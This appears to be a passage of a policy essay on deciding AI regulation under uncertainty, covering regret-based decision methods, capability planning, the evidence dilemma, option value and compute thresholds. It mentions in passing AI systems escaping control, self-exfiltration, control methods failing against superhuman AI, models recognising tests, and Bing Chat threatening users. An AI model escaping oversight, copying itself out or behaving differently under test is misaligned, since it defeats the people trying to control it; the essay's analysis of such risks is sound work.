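The table applies the method to a small example with invented scores, where higher is better. "Preparedness" means monitoring AI companies, protecting their models from theft and giving officials emergency powers to shut systems down. A policy's regret in each future, shown in brackets, is the gap between its score and the best score any of the three policies gets in that future.

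| Policy | Gradual progress | Fast and controllable progress | Fast and uncontrolled progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special measures | 100 (0) | 90 (5) | −1,000 (1,000) | 1,000 |
| Preparedness | 95 (5) | 95 (0) | −400 (400) | 400 |
| Halt | 40 (60) | 30 (65) | 0 (0) | 65 |

If progress is fast and controllable, for example, preparedness scores best, with 95. The halt scores 30, so its regret is 65.

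Under minimax regret, officials choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the halt. They would give up more than half the benefits of AI in two of the futures to avoid a disaster in the other.

Now suppose preparedness works better and scores −50 in the uncontrolled future instead of −400. Its largest regret falls to 50, so minimax regret selects preparedness. The choice switches when preparedness scores −65 in that future. Maximin would still select the halt, because it depends only on each policy's worst score, not on what the halt gives up in the other two futures.

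The choice therefore depends on how much monitoring, security and emergency powers would help if AI were already getting out of control, and people disagree about that at least as much as about the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably score preparedness close to −1,000, since they think a superintelligence would act faster than any human institution. Someone who expects dangerous AI to be only a little better than people at hacking and persuasion might score it around −50.

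Lempert and colleagues suggest asking what officials would have to believe to prefer one option over another. Let p be the chance of the uncontrolled future, and suppose the other two futures are equally likely, so the halt averages 35 across them.

Preparedness: 95 × (1 − p) − 400 × p  
Halt: 35 × (1 − p) + 0 × p  
The two are equal when p = 60 ÷ 460 ≈ 13%

If preparedness scores −400 in the uncontrolled future, the halt has the higher expected value only when the chance of that future is above 13%. If preparedness scores −50, the chance must be above 55%. Someone who accepts Turner's one-in-three estimate of an AI takeover would choose the halt in the first case and preparedness in the second, without changing that estimate. Someone who puts the chance at 10% would choose preparedness in both.

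An analyst using Robust Decision Making would then try to improve the policies, either by finding measures that would raise the −400 score or by reducing the halt's drawbacks. A halt that let people keep using more of today's AI might score 60, 50 and 0. Its largest regret would be 45, lower than that of even the better version of preparedness.

### How good is good enough?

People who use Robust Decision Making often recommend robust satisficing, which means choosing the policy that does well enough in the widest range of futures. In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) ask whether this is a rational way to decide. They think its appeal comes from a reasonable worry that the best policy under one guess about the probabilities could be disastrous under others that the evidence doesn't rule out. But the method is too new, they note, and the decisions it informs too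 long-term, for anyone to know whether people who use it decide better, so the case for it has to rest on theory.

Mogensen and Thorstad offer a theoretical argument for robust satisficing based on voting. In it, each plausible set of probabilities is a voter choosing a climate policy. If 60% prefer a carbon tax combined with subsidies and 40% prefer the tax alone, the combination wins. But if someone splits the combination into a version with generous subsidies and a version with small ones, the 60% may divide evenly between them. The tax alone would then win with 40%, even though the majority still prefers a combination. Letting voters approve every policy they find acceptable avoids this problem, because most of the 60% will approve both versions. Robust satisficing resembles approval voting because its test is whether a policy is acceptable under each set of probabilities, not whether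 it is the best.

The argument works only if "acceptable" has a fixed meaning. Analysts at RAND usually define it by regret, so a policy is acceptable if it performs almost as well as the best one available. Mogensen and Thorstad object that whether a policy is acceptable can then depend on which other policies are being considered.

Minimax regret has the same weakness. Suppose someone adds a crash programme to build superintelligence first, which scores 100, 500 and −1,000 in the three futures of the worked example. Its largest regret is 1,000, so nobody following the rule would choose it. But it raises the best score in the second future to 500, which increases the largest regret to 470 for the halt and only 405 for preparedness. The rule now selects preparedness instead of the halt. It seems wrong for officials to drop the halt because of a fourth policy that they rejected.

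Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed threshold, especially for global catastrophes. If people discovered that runaway warming was about to make the Earth uninhabitable and that nothing could have stopped it, every policy would have zero regret, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe. That is a good reason not to define catastrophe by regret. It matters less for choosing between policies, because a future in which every policy ends in the same disaster gives no reason to prefer any of them.

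A fixed threshold also doesn't account for how badly a policy fails. If an acceptable score is 0 or more, the halt passes in all three futures, while preparedness and no special measures each pass in two. Those two policies then count as equally good, even though preparedness scores −400 in the worst future and no special measures scores −1,000. If an acceptable score is 50 or more, the halt passes in none of the futures, so officials would need to argue about the threshold as carefully as they argue about the policies.

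A policy can even be acceptable in every future and still be a poor choice. One that scored 10, 10 and 0 would meet the lower threshold each time, though it is never better than the halt and usually worse. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest avoiding this by treating robustness as a necessary condition, then choosing among the robust policies on other grounds.

### Who chooses the futures?

Supporters of robust policies say these policies avoid relying on probabilities nobody can justify. The most serious objection is that choosing which futures to test implicitly relies on such probabilities.

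Suppose that a policy is acceptable if it comes within 10 points of the best. In the worked example, preparedness is then acceptable in two futures and the halt in one. Now suppose an analyst who worries about loss of control replaces the uncontrolled future with eight versions of it, in which AI escapes through a power company, a bank, a military network and so on. The halt is now acceptable in eight of the ten futures and preparedness in two. The analyst has in effect raised the probability of losing control from one in three to eight in ten, although nothing about the world has changed.

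Mogensen and Thorstad consider a reply to the objection for the version of the method that counts sets of probabilities instead of futures. When there is very little evidence, a perfectly rational person might hold a range of probabilities, none of which is the correct one. Counting how many members of the range favour a policy would then not be a guess about which of them is true. Someone who counts futures can't give this reply, because exactly one future will happen. They conclude that the objection is harder to answer when counting futures, and the example of the ten futures suggests they are right.

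This kind of duplication doesn't affect minimax regret, which compares only the largest regret of each policy. But adding a single future can reverse the result. Suppose that a halt drives development into a secret military project, which then loses control of a system that open development would have kept safe. The halt scores −1,000 in that future and preparedness scores 95, so the halt's largest regret is 1,095 and minimax regret selects preparedness. That future belongs on the list only if it is plausible, which seems hard to judge without a rough idea of its probability.

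Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that the list will be incomplete as well as biased, because analysts tend to imagine disasters like those that have already happened. They propose that one team write detailed stories of AI catastrophes while a separate team, working like insurance underwriters, estimates the probability and cost of each. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. The government has asked them to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, at a given time and with a given wind. Keeping the teams apart should help, since people who have just written a vivid story are poor judges of how likely it is. The underwriters would still have no record of similar events, so their figures for superintelligence would be opinions too.

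The objection shows that every method requires judgement about what is likely. Robust Decision Making is still useful if officials use the analysis to find the probabilities at which the better choice changes. If the halt becomes the better choice only when the chance of losing control is above 13%, a legislator who can't say whether that chance is 5% or 10% may not need to settle the question.

### Planning for influenza and meeting COVID-19

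An influenza pandemic was at the top of Britain's register of national risks from 2008 to 2020. The ranking was reasonable, but the pandemic that came was caused by a coronavirus. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) report in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that the preparations had not anticipated people spreading the disease without symptoms. A plan to find and isolate people who feel ill will miss many who are infectious but feel fine. Mengesha and colleagues say this made the response ineffective, which probably puts too much weight on one cause. But the case does show that officials can be right about the type of disaster and still prepare for the wrong one.

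Britain would have needed some of the same abilities for either disease, such as testing large numbers of people quickly. Capability-based planning starts from this observation. Planners collect many scenarios, ask what a government would need to be able to do in each, and prioritise the abilities that recur. Defence and homeland security departments have used the approach for years, and in August 2026 Mengesha and colleagues completed a pilot of it for AI crises.

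They began with four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, the use of AI to concentrate power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. To avoid picking only the scenarios that came to mind, they built a grid for each kind from three yes-or-no questions. For loss of control, the questions were whether a few actors or many had access to the AI, whether the harm was tangible, and whether the AI had improved itself. Three questions give eight combinations, and they looked for a scenario to fit each, preferring the more severe when several fitted. The paper gives the total as 28 scenarios in one place and 29 in another.

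The grid was a response to a failure in American planning for national emergencies. The United States once used 15 planning scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, so the resulting list of capabilities leaned heavily towards terrorism too. Somebody still has to choose a grid's questions, so it can be biased in the same way, but it lets outsiders see those choices.

Next, the team described each capability as an action and a target, such as cutting off an AI system that people are already using. For every scenario, raters judged whether the scenario called for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also rated its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales. Finally, the team calculated the share of scenarios in which each capability met each of five rules.

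| Rule | What a capability must do in a scenario to count |
|---|---|
| No regret | Help at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive only | Change the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do no harm | Help at least partly, at no cost beyond money and effort |
| Load-bearing | Help at least partly, and have no substitute |
| Worst case | Meet the load-bearing rule in a scenario that threatens human existence |

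Coordination ranked high under nearly every rule. Getting the right institutions working on the crisis and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top, whether a government wanted to avoid side effects or to insure against the worst. Mengesha and colleagues think that if this result holds up, governments could act on it before they agree on how much risk to accept. For example, governments could decide now which agency would lead in each kind of crisis and check whether officials know whom to call at the AI companies.

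The exception was the rule that counts only decisive capabilities. Under that rule, getting institutions working qualified in 4% of scenarios, while cutting off AI systems in use qualified in 32%, the highest share of any capability. The other four rules all accept capabilities that help partly, so their agreement isn't very surprising. The pilot suggests that coordination helps in many crises but is rarely enough to stop one.

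The results for loss of control are more worrying. Some of those scenarios needed as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities the team rated, with no substitutes, so a government with 11 of them might be little better off than one with none. In 62% of the cases where a loss-of-control scenario needed a capability, the raters thought a government could not improvise it. The figure for cyberattacks was 36%, probably because governments already have agencies that deal with them.

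These numbers are very tentative. The team listed 65 capabilities but had time to rate only 13, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves. The other 52 could change the ranking. Only seven scenarios threatened human existence, so the worst-case results are based on very little data. The pilot also gave every scenario equal weight, and Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the choice of scenarios an implicit weighting. Counting futures has the same problem. Rating everything properly would take thousands of expert judgements. The pilot provides better evidence that a government could carry out such an exercise than of what it would find.

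### Narayanan and Kapoor's resilience programme

Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject numerical estimates of extinction risk, list their own robust policies in the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They argue that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did. They accept that this could be wrong, so they want policies that would still help, or at least do no harm, if it is. Their general strategy is resilience, which means acting before a shock to reduce the damage it does.

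They sort the measures into four groups:

- **Strengthening society generally**, for example by protecting a free press and fair labour markets.
- **Building the ability to respond**, through research on AI risks, technical experts in government, international cooperation and rules requiring developers to disclose more.
- **Direct defences**, such as early warning systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and protection for whistleblowers.
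- **Spreading AI and its oversight widely**, through competition, openly released models, AI tools for defenders and several regulators instead of one.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the first three groups as "no regret" policies that help whatever happens. They admit that the fourth could make a superintelligence harder to control, but they cautiously recommend it and say governments should be ready to change course.

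The fourth group fails its own test of robustness, and changing course after a model is released may not be possible if open models turn out to be dangerous. A government can merge two regulators or withdraw a subsidy, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger case against the opposite approach, which they call nonproliferation. It would keep powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open models. They argue that the knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread and that training keeps getting cheaper, so such controls would have to become steadily harsher to keep working. The controls would also create single points of failure. A country that relies on keeping one model secret has no other defence if somebody steals it.

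Kapoor and Narayanan gave examples of resilience in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026). When computer worms began causing billions of dollars of damage, companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and fixed it faster. Governments didn't restrict internet access. For a while during this rough transition, a 15-year-old could knock major websites offline. Programs that find flaws on a scale no human could match have been free to download for years, and defenders have made good use of them. For biological attacks, they suggest screening orders for synthetic biology products and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker had used AI.

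These are good examples of resilience against people who misuse AI, but weaker evidence about an AI system that pursues its own goals and is better than its opponents at finding flaws. The defenders beat the worms partly because they could use the same tools as the attackers and knew their own systems better. A defender facing a superintelligence would have neither advantage unless it had a trustworthy AI of similar ability.

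### Are cheap measures too weak for the worst future?

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk with some of their main critics. Those critics, including Kokotajlo, had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly becomes superintelligent. The two sides disagree about almost everything beyond the next few years, but both support alignment research, independent audits of AI companies, more technical expertise in government and protection for whistleblowers. They also agree that today's AI should not control critical systems and that governments should watch for companies secretly automating their own research.

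This agreement gives officials a good reason to adopt these measures, but the two sides still disagree about whether the measures are enough. Narayanan and Kapoor think that methods of controlling AI can manage much of the danger even if nobody solves alignment. *AI 2027* says this is true only of weaker systems. It predicts that these methods will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, leaving alignment as the only protection. On this view, preparedness alone scores much closer to −400 than to −50 in the worked example.

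They also think there may be little time to build resilience. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the most aggressive users of AI, not cautious hospitals and courts, will set its pace. AI companies can use a new model in their own research immediately. If that research produced superintelligence within a year or two, a ten-year programme to secure schools, hospitals and power grids would be only partly finished.

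In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on the ability to regulate well later, by hiring experts, collecting information and passing flexible legal powers. They argue that this preparation would be useful in a wide range of futures, and that governments can't wait until the danger is obvious to begin, because it takes years. But they acknowledge that it might no longer be sufficient if severe risks were appearing and transformative AI was close.

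They may also underestimate the downsides, because the only significant one they count is the money spent. Flexible powers can be dangerous in the wrong hands. One of the four kinds of crisis in the capability pilot was the use of AI to concentrate power, and in some of those crises the government itself could be the threat. An emergency power to take control of AI systems would then make things worse. A measure that seems to have few downsides in the scenarios considered may still do serious harm in one that was left out.

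The argument that cheap measures are too weak doesn't show that a halt would be strong enough. The worked example gives the halt a score of 0 in the worst future because it assumes the halt succeeds. Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute that score as firmly as *AI 2027* would dispute the −50 for preparedness. By May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor thought that adversaries could match the best models within months, so restrictions would delay adversaries only briefly.

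Supporters of a halt also have reason to want the more modest measures, because a halt would depend on many of them. A government can't enforce a limit on training runs without experts who understand them, information from the companies and working relations with other countries. The political risk is that legislators who have passed a bill on audits and whistleblowers may feel they have dealt with AI and be slower to consider anything stronger.

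Even measures that impose little burden are hard to pass. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, point out that resilience requires many agencies, companies and local bodies to act together, which the American government is bad at organizing, while a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. In May 2026 they were still waiting for concrete federal action on transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, all of which both sides had endorsed.

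## Should governments act now or wait for better evidence?

Many legislators who delay even modest measures say they want better evidence first. Bengio and colleagues call their problem the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

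Choosing between acting now and waiting is harder for superintelligence than for most risks, because the only conclusive evidence for some of the assumptions would be the disaster itself. Legislators who wait for conclusive evidence of those assumptions will act too late. Waiting for weaker evidence can still be sensible, but only if legislators say what evidence would be enough and make sure someone is collecting it.

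### Is the evidence good enough to rely on?

In 2024 the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors called for AI policy based on science and evidence. They said governments should adopt "highly committal" policies only against risks that meet a high standard of evidence. Bommasani and a slightly different group, including Narayanan, developed the case in 2025. Drawing on an earlier report led by Bengio, they listed scams, fake intimate images and unreliable output among the harms that AI already causes. They found only partial evidence for AI-assisted hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

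They also asked governments to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning the danger that AI adds to existing technology such as search engines. This concept is useful for assessing a chatbot that explains how to make a poison, since the recipe may already be online. It is less useful for assessing loss of control, because search engines pose no such risk and AI therefore adds all of it.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) agrees that policy needs evidence but argues that the evidence available now is biased, so a government that relies on it will keep neglecting the same dangers. For example, companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and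 a system can work well until the day it fails, as the space shuttle *Challenger* did for nine flights before it broke apart during launch in 1986.

Selective disclosure can happen even when a company invites scrutiny. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) presents METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. That is a respectable reason, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to check the conclusions, and METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

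Casper and colleagues mostly describe biases that make AI look safer than it is. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect a bias in the other direction, with people who already fear extinction being more likely to take up forecasting it. Biased evidence is a reason to be less certain, but it doesn't show that the missing evidence would be alarming.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

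They list 15 such measures, including registering the most advanced models, paying outsiders to assess them, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Companies have a reason not to produce this evidence voluntarily. Lawyers advise them to be careful about writing down dangers, because an opposing lawyer could later show the document to a jury. A company that records the dangers it finds may be worse off in court than one that never looked for them. If every company had to keep such records, and courts could compare them, careful companies would be better protected.

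Casper and colleagues answer two industry complaints about reporting rules. The first is that the rules are burdensome, and they reply that the largest developers have already promised to do the most burdensome items, such as risk assessments. The second is that the information could persuade legislators to pass stricter laws, and they reply that evidence is supposed to inform such decisions. They probably underestimate the burden and overestimate the benefit. A company can satisfy a reporting rule with a hundred pages that nobody learns anything from, and no report can reveal a danger that the company itself has missed.

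The two camps are closer than their papers' titles suggest, since Bommasani's group also asked for testing before release, more disclosure and legal protection for outside researchers. California has also moved toward disclosure. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers, and said that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. A year later he signed SB 53, which mostly requires developers to disclose information. The camps still disagree about whether weak evidence can ever justify a rule as strict as a halt.

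### Tobacco and the demand for proof

In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to do nothing about smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues print his words beside a 1990 argument against action on climate change and a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed SB 1047, and ask readers to guess which is which. They also cite S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who had helped the company delay regulation and later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

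The comparison with tobacco is limited because the evidence against smoking was already strong by 1965. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill had linked it to lung cancer in 1950, and the US Surgeon General had reported in 1964 that it caused the disease in men. The industry was spreading doubt about a danger that researchers had measured by counting deaths. Researchers have no such deaths to count for superintelligence, and much of the doubt about its dangers would remain even if every AI company published its internal records.

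Similarity to the tobacco lobby's wording doesn't prove much against a call for better evidence either. In 1998 a British doctor suggested that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might cause autism. People who wanted better evidence before withdrawing the vaccine were right, even though they could have used the same sentences as the tobacco lobby.

Another difference is that tobacco companies denied the danger in public, whereas more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in the summer of 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). A cynic could answer that talk of danger makes a product sound powerful, and that rules may hurt small rivals more than large companies.

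The tobacco case is still a good reason to ask who holds the evidence and who gains from delay. According to Casper and colleagues, five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had ties to AI companies that the article didn't list. It later added a general note about unlisted affiliations, and the 2025 version names such ties. Compulsory disclosure is a sensible response, and a legislator can support it without believing that AI companies lie as tobacco companies did.

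### Who has to justify what?

If nobody can show that superintelligence is dangerous and nobody can show that it is safe, the side without the burden of proof wins.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that officials must be able to justify a law to the citizens whose freedom it limits, and must not base it on controversial beliefs that those citizens could reasonably reject. Philosophers call this requirement public justification. It doesn't apply to a tipster giving odds on a horse race, because people are free to ignore the tip, but they can't ignore a law. Under this requirement, a government that wanted to stop companies from releasing open models would have to explain to the people who benefit from those models why a speculative risk is reason enough to give them up.

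Tokson replies that this principle would invalidate a huge number of existing laws if taken seriously. He has a point, because reasonable people disagree about speed limits, drug approvals and how central banks should respond to inflation. He imagines a government agency whose scientists report that a new technology could do enormous harm to civilians, but can't say how likely this is. Few people would want the agency to wait for a probability estimate before doing anything.

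A weaker version of the principle survives this objection. Rawls thought that officials could appeal to the conclusions of science "when these are not controversial". That standard allows a law against asbestos today, but not a law justified by a 10% chance of extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that because the state coerces people, it must justify its policies on grounds they could not reasonably reject. Someone more worried about companies imposing risks on the public could demand the same of companies. When a company releases a powerful model, people who never agreed to the risk have to bear it, and many of them could reasonably reject the company's reassurances. The company's belief that its model is safe may therefore not be enough to justify the release.

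The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Governments would lift it only once scientists broadly agreed that developers could build such a system safely and keep it under control, and only if the public strongly supported the work. This is nearly the opposite of Narayanan and Kapoor's position. Experts are too divided to meet either standard, so development would be prohibited under the Statement's rule and permitted under Narayanan and Kapoor's.

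The statement is also vague about what consensus would end the prohibition. It could mean 70% of researchers or 95%, and the researchers could be only computer scientists or also include economists and biologists. Without a clearer definition, opponents can fairly say that the prohibition might never end.

It seems more reasonable to require stronger evidence for more burdensome policies. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this. They think officials need less rigorous justification for lower-stakes measures, such as preparing for economic disruption. Tokson allows that regulation may be unjustified if it would probably prevent more good than harm. By this standard, a rule about reporting incidents needs little evidence, while a worldwide halt needs a great deal. People can agree on the reporting rule even if they still disagree about how much evidence a halt needs.

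### What is waiting worth?

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, explained why it can be better to postpone an irreversible decision. A government that leaves a valley wild this year can still build a dam next year, but it can't restore the valley after flooding it. If officials expect to learn more in the meantime, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, which economists call option value.

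Suppose that deploying an AI system gains 100 if it is safe and loses 900 if it is not, and that there is a 5% chance that it is unsafe. Waiting loses 10 but allows time for a test. If the test finds a danger, nobody deploys the system, and the only loss is the 10 from waiting.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 900 | 50 |
| Wait for a test that settles the matter | 0.95 × 100 − 10 | 85 |
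| Wait for a test that misses half the dangers | 0.95 × 100 − 0.025 × 900 − 10 | 62.5 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then deploy | 50 − 10 | 40 |

Deploying now looks acceptable, since it is worth 50 and that is better than nothing, but waiting for the test is worth much more. Even a poor test justifies the delay if it catches more than 22% of the dangers. But if the test that misses half the dangers also raised false alarms on more than about 13% of safe systems, deploying at once would be better.

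The last row shows that waiting helps only if people learn something in the meantime. A government that postpones a decision without funding research or requiring companies to run tests accepts the drawbacks of delay without gaining any benefit.

Companies may not wait even when waiting would be better for society. Suppose a company would get the whole gain of 100 but bear only a tenth of the loss of 900, with other people bearing the rest. Deploying now is then worth 90.5 to the company (95 − 4.5), while waiting for a perfect test is worth 85. A rule that makes the company wait would benefit society, even though the company has correctly calculated its own interest.

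The same logic is a reason to be slow about passing a law that is hard to repeal. Suppose the chance of danger is 20%, and compare deployment with a permanent ban and a temporary hold that lasts until a perfect test is finished:

Deploy now: 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 900 = −100  
Permanent ban: 0  
Hold, test, then decide: 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70

The permanent ban is better than deployment but worse than the hold, because a legislature that has permanently banned a safe system can't act on evidence of its safety when that evidence arrives.

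Legislatures often can't impose a hold quickly, and companies carry on while officials study the question. Whether delay is wise then depends on how soon the disaster might come. Let q be the chance that a dangerous system does its damage before the study ends. Leaving out the cost of the study, delay is worth:

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × q × 900 = 80 − 180q

Waiting beats the permanent ban only if q is below about 44%. So an official who expects any danger to be decades away should wait, while one who thinks it will probably arrive within a year should pass the ban, even though they agree about everything else.

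Legislators can also make a law easier to undo by giving it an expiry date, so that it lapses unless renewed, or by specifying in advance a test result that would end it. The calculations above assume that somebody will run a decisive test, which is optimistic for superintelligence. If a test would catch only a few dangers, option value gives little reason to wait for it.

### Plans with triggers

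Officials can decide now what they will do if certain evidence appears, so they don't have to choose between acting now and waiting. For example, a town beside a river might agree that if the water reaches four metres, the council will evacuate the low streets. The plan has an indicator (the height of the water), a threshold (four metres), a prepared measure (the evacuation) and a responsible body (the council). Planners call the condition that starts the measure a trigger, and they call a plan built around several triggers an adaptive plan.

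Triggers, which put a measure into effect only when a set condition is met, can help people who disagree about the future agree on a policy. An official who thinks AI will soon plateau can vote for strict measures that start only if progress continues, expecting they never will, and a more worried colleague can vote for the same bill expecting to need it. Bommasani and colleagues recommended such if-then plans in 2025 for this reason, and noted that governments already use them for disasters and for managing the economy.

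Several AI plans already have this form:

| Plan | Indicator | Threshold | Prepared measure | Responsible body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' if-then commitments | Tests for dangerous abilities | Levels the company defines, such as OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" | Stronger safeguards, or no release without them | A body inside the company |
| California's SB 53 | Computation used in training | 10^26 operations, with extra duties for companies earning over $500 million a year | Publish safety information and report serious incidents | State emergency office and attorney general |
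| EU AI Act | Computation used in training | 10^25 operations | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents | European Commission |

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, thinks the developers' commitments use triggers well, since they name who decides and what the company must document. But each company decides alone, and each danger has its own trigger. No trigger covers a model that copies itself out of a company's computers and then fails to improve itself, an event that would leave everyone unsure how worried to be. Mengesha also notes that Anthropic allows weaker safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without them. This protects a careful company from losing to a careless one, but it also makes the safeguards depend on the least careful competitor.

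Laws are harder to abandon than promises. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they identify and manage catastrophic risks, and fines them up to $1 million per violation. The EU AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model above its threshold poses a systemic risk unless the developer can show otherwise, and lets the Commission designate models below the threshold as well. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, August 2026) reports that the Commission gained these enforcement powers on 2 August. Both laws require developers to test and disclose once a model crosses the threshold, but neither stops them from training larger models.

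Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, operators of power grids and similar systems, and government agencies would file their if-then plans for a shared list of scenarios. A public authority would look for gaps and conflicts in the plans. Participants might have to post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when the conditions in their own plan were met. The registry is a good idea for governments that already trust one another's filings, but a company may keep its promises vague to avoid losing its bond.

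### Who decides that a threshold has been crossed?

People who agreed to a trigger because they thought it would never be met have a reason to dispute it once it is met. AI indicators are also easier to dispute than a town's river gauge. METR and Anthropic's researchers saw the same internal evidence on how far AI was speeding up research, and both remained quite uncertain about how to combine it. A law that relied on that evidence would need to give someone the authority to decide whether the trigger had been met, and set a deadline for the decision.

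Acting too early and acting too late both carry risks. Mengesha points out that a policy trigger that goes off too early loses credibility and creates pressure to loosen it, while one that goes off too late lets harm build up. Uncertainty about the threshold can also undermine cooperation before anything happens. In experiments on climate change, players could avoid a catastrophe only if their combined contributions were large enough. When nobody knew how much money was enough, contributions collapsed, even though the players understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate.

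Officials can make disputes less damaging by reserving stronger measures for more reliable indicators. If a doubtful indicator leads only to an inspection, a false alarm wastes a few weeks, but every company has a reason to dispute a reading that would lead to a worldwide halt.

### Does training compute still track danger?

Legislators chose computation as an indicator because a company knows the figure before a model is finished, and because larger training runs used to produce the most capable models fairly reliably. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures that weaken the second reason. He disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Many models that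 one might have expected SB 53 to cover therefore fall below its threshold.

Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs of training compute could miss capable models if used alone, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had escaped regulation for this reason. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, which makes the advice easier to trust.

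The disclosure is less damaging than it first looks. It covers most of the year's Claude models, but a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic's largest ones may well have used more computation. A company with even one model above the threshold still has duties under SB 53, though the duties attached to each release don't apply to its smaller models. Kaplan also thinks computation is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

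The trend is a bigger problem than the present gap. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms make training about three times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need only 10^25 in about two years, and 10^24 in about four. Lowering the threshold tenfold therefore works for about two years, after which legislators must lower it again and regulate many more developers. SB 53 partly addresses this by having a state department recommend updates every year, but the legislature still has to pass them.

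A treaty that relied on compute limits would have the same difficulty. backslashN worries about plans in which governments monitor every large group of AI chips but let researchers publish new algorithms freely. If a modest, unmonitored group of chips is enough to build a dangerous system, the published algorithms help whoever owns those chips. Scher and colleagues' proposed limit of 10^24 operations is a hundred times lower than SB 53's, so it would still have covered a model trained with 5 × 10^25. But the limit would have to keep falling to stay useful, and as it fell, inspectors would have more and more computers to find.

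How much harm a badly set compute threshold does depends on what the rule requires. Casper and colleagues defended compute thresholds for process rules because a bad threshold would at worst make some companies do unnecessary paperwork. Their argument still works, but it barely addresses models that are too small to be covered. If a rule requires only registration, a low threshold is the obvious choice. If it prohibits training, a low threshold stops many harmless models and a high one misses dangerous ones.

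Other indicators also have weaknesses. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that each company set limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross a limit until it has reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Loss would reflect improvements in algorithms as well as increases in computing power. But Kaplan points out that it measures a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A company could stay within the limit and still use reinforcement learning to make its model far more capable.

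Officials could test abilities directly, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Models can also recognise some tests. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. These measures relate more closely to what people fear than the size of a training run does, although a company could report them selectively. Anthropic plans to give several outside organisations enough access to check them.

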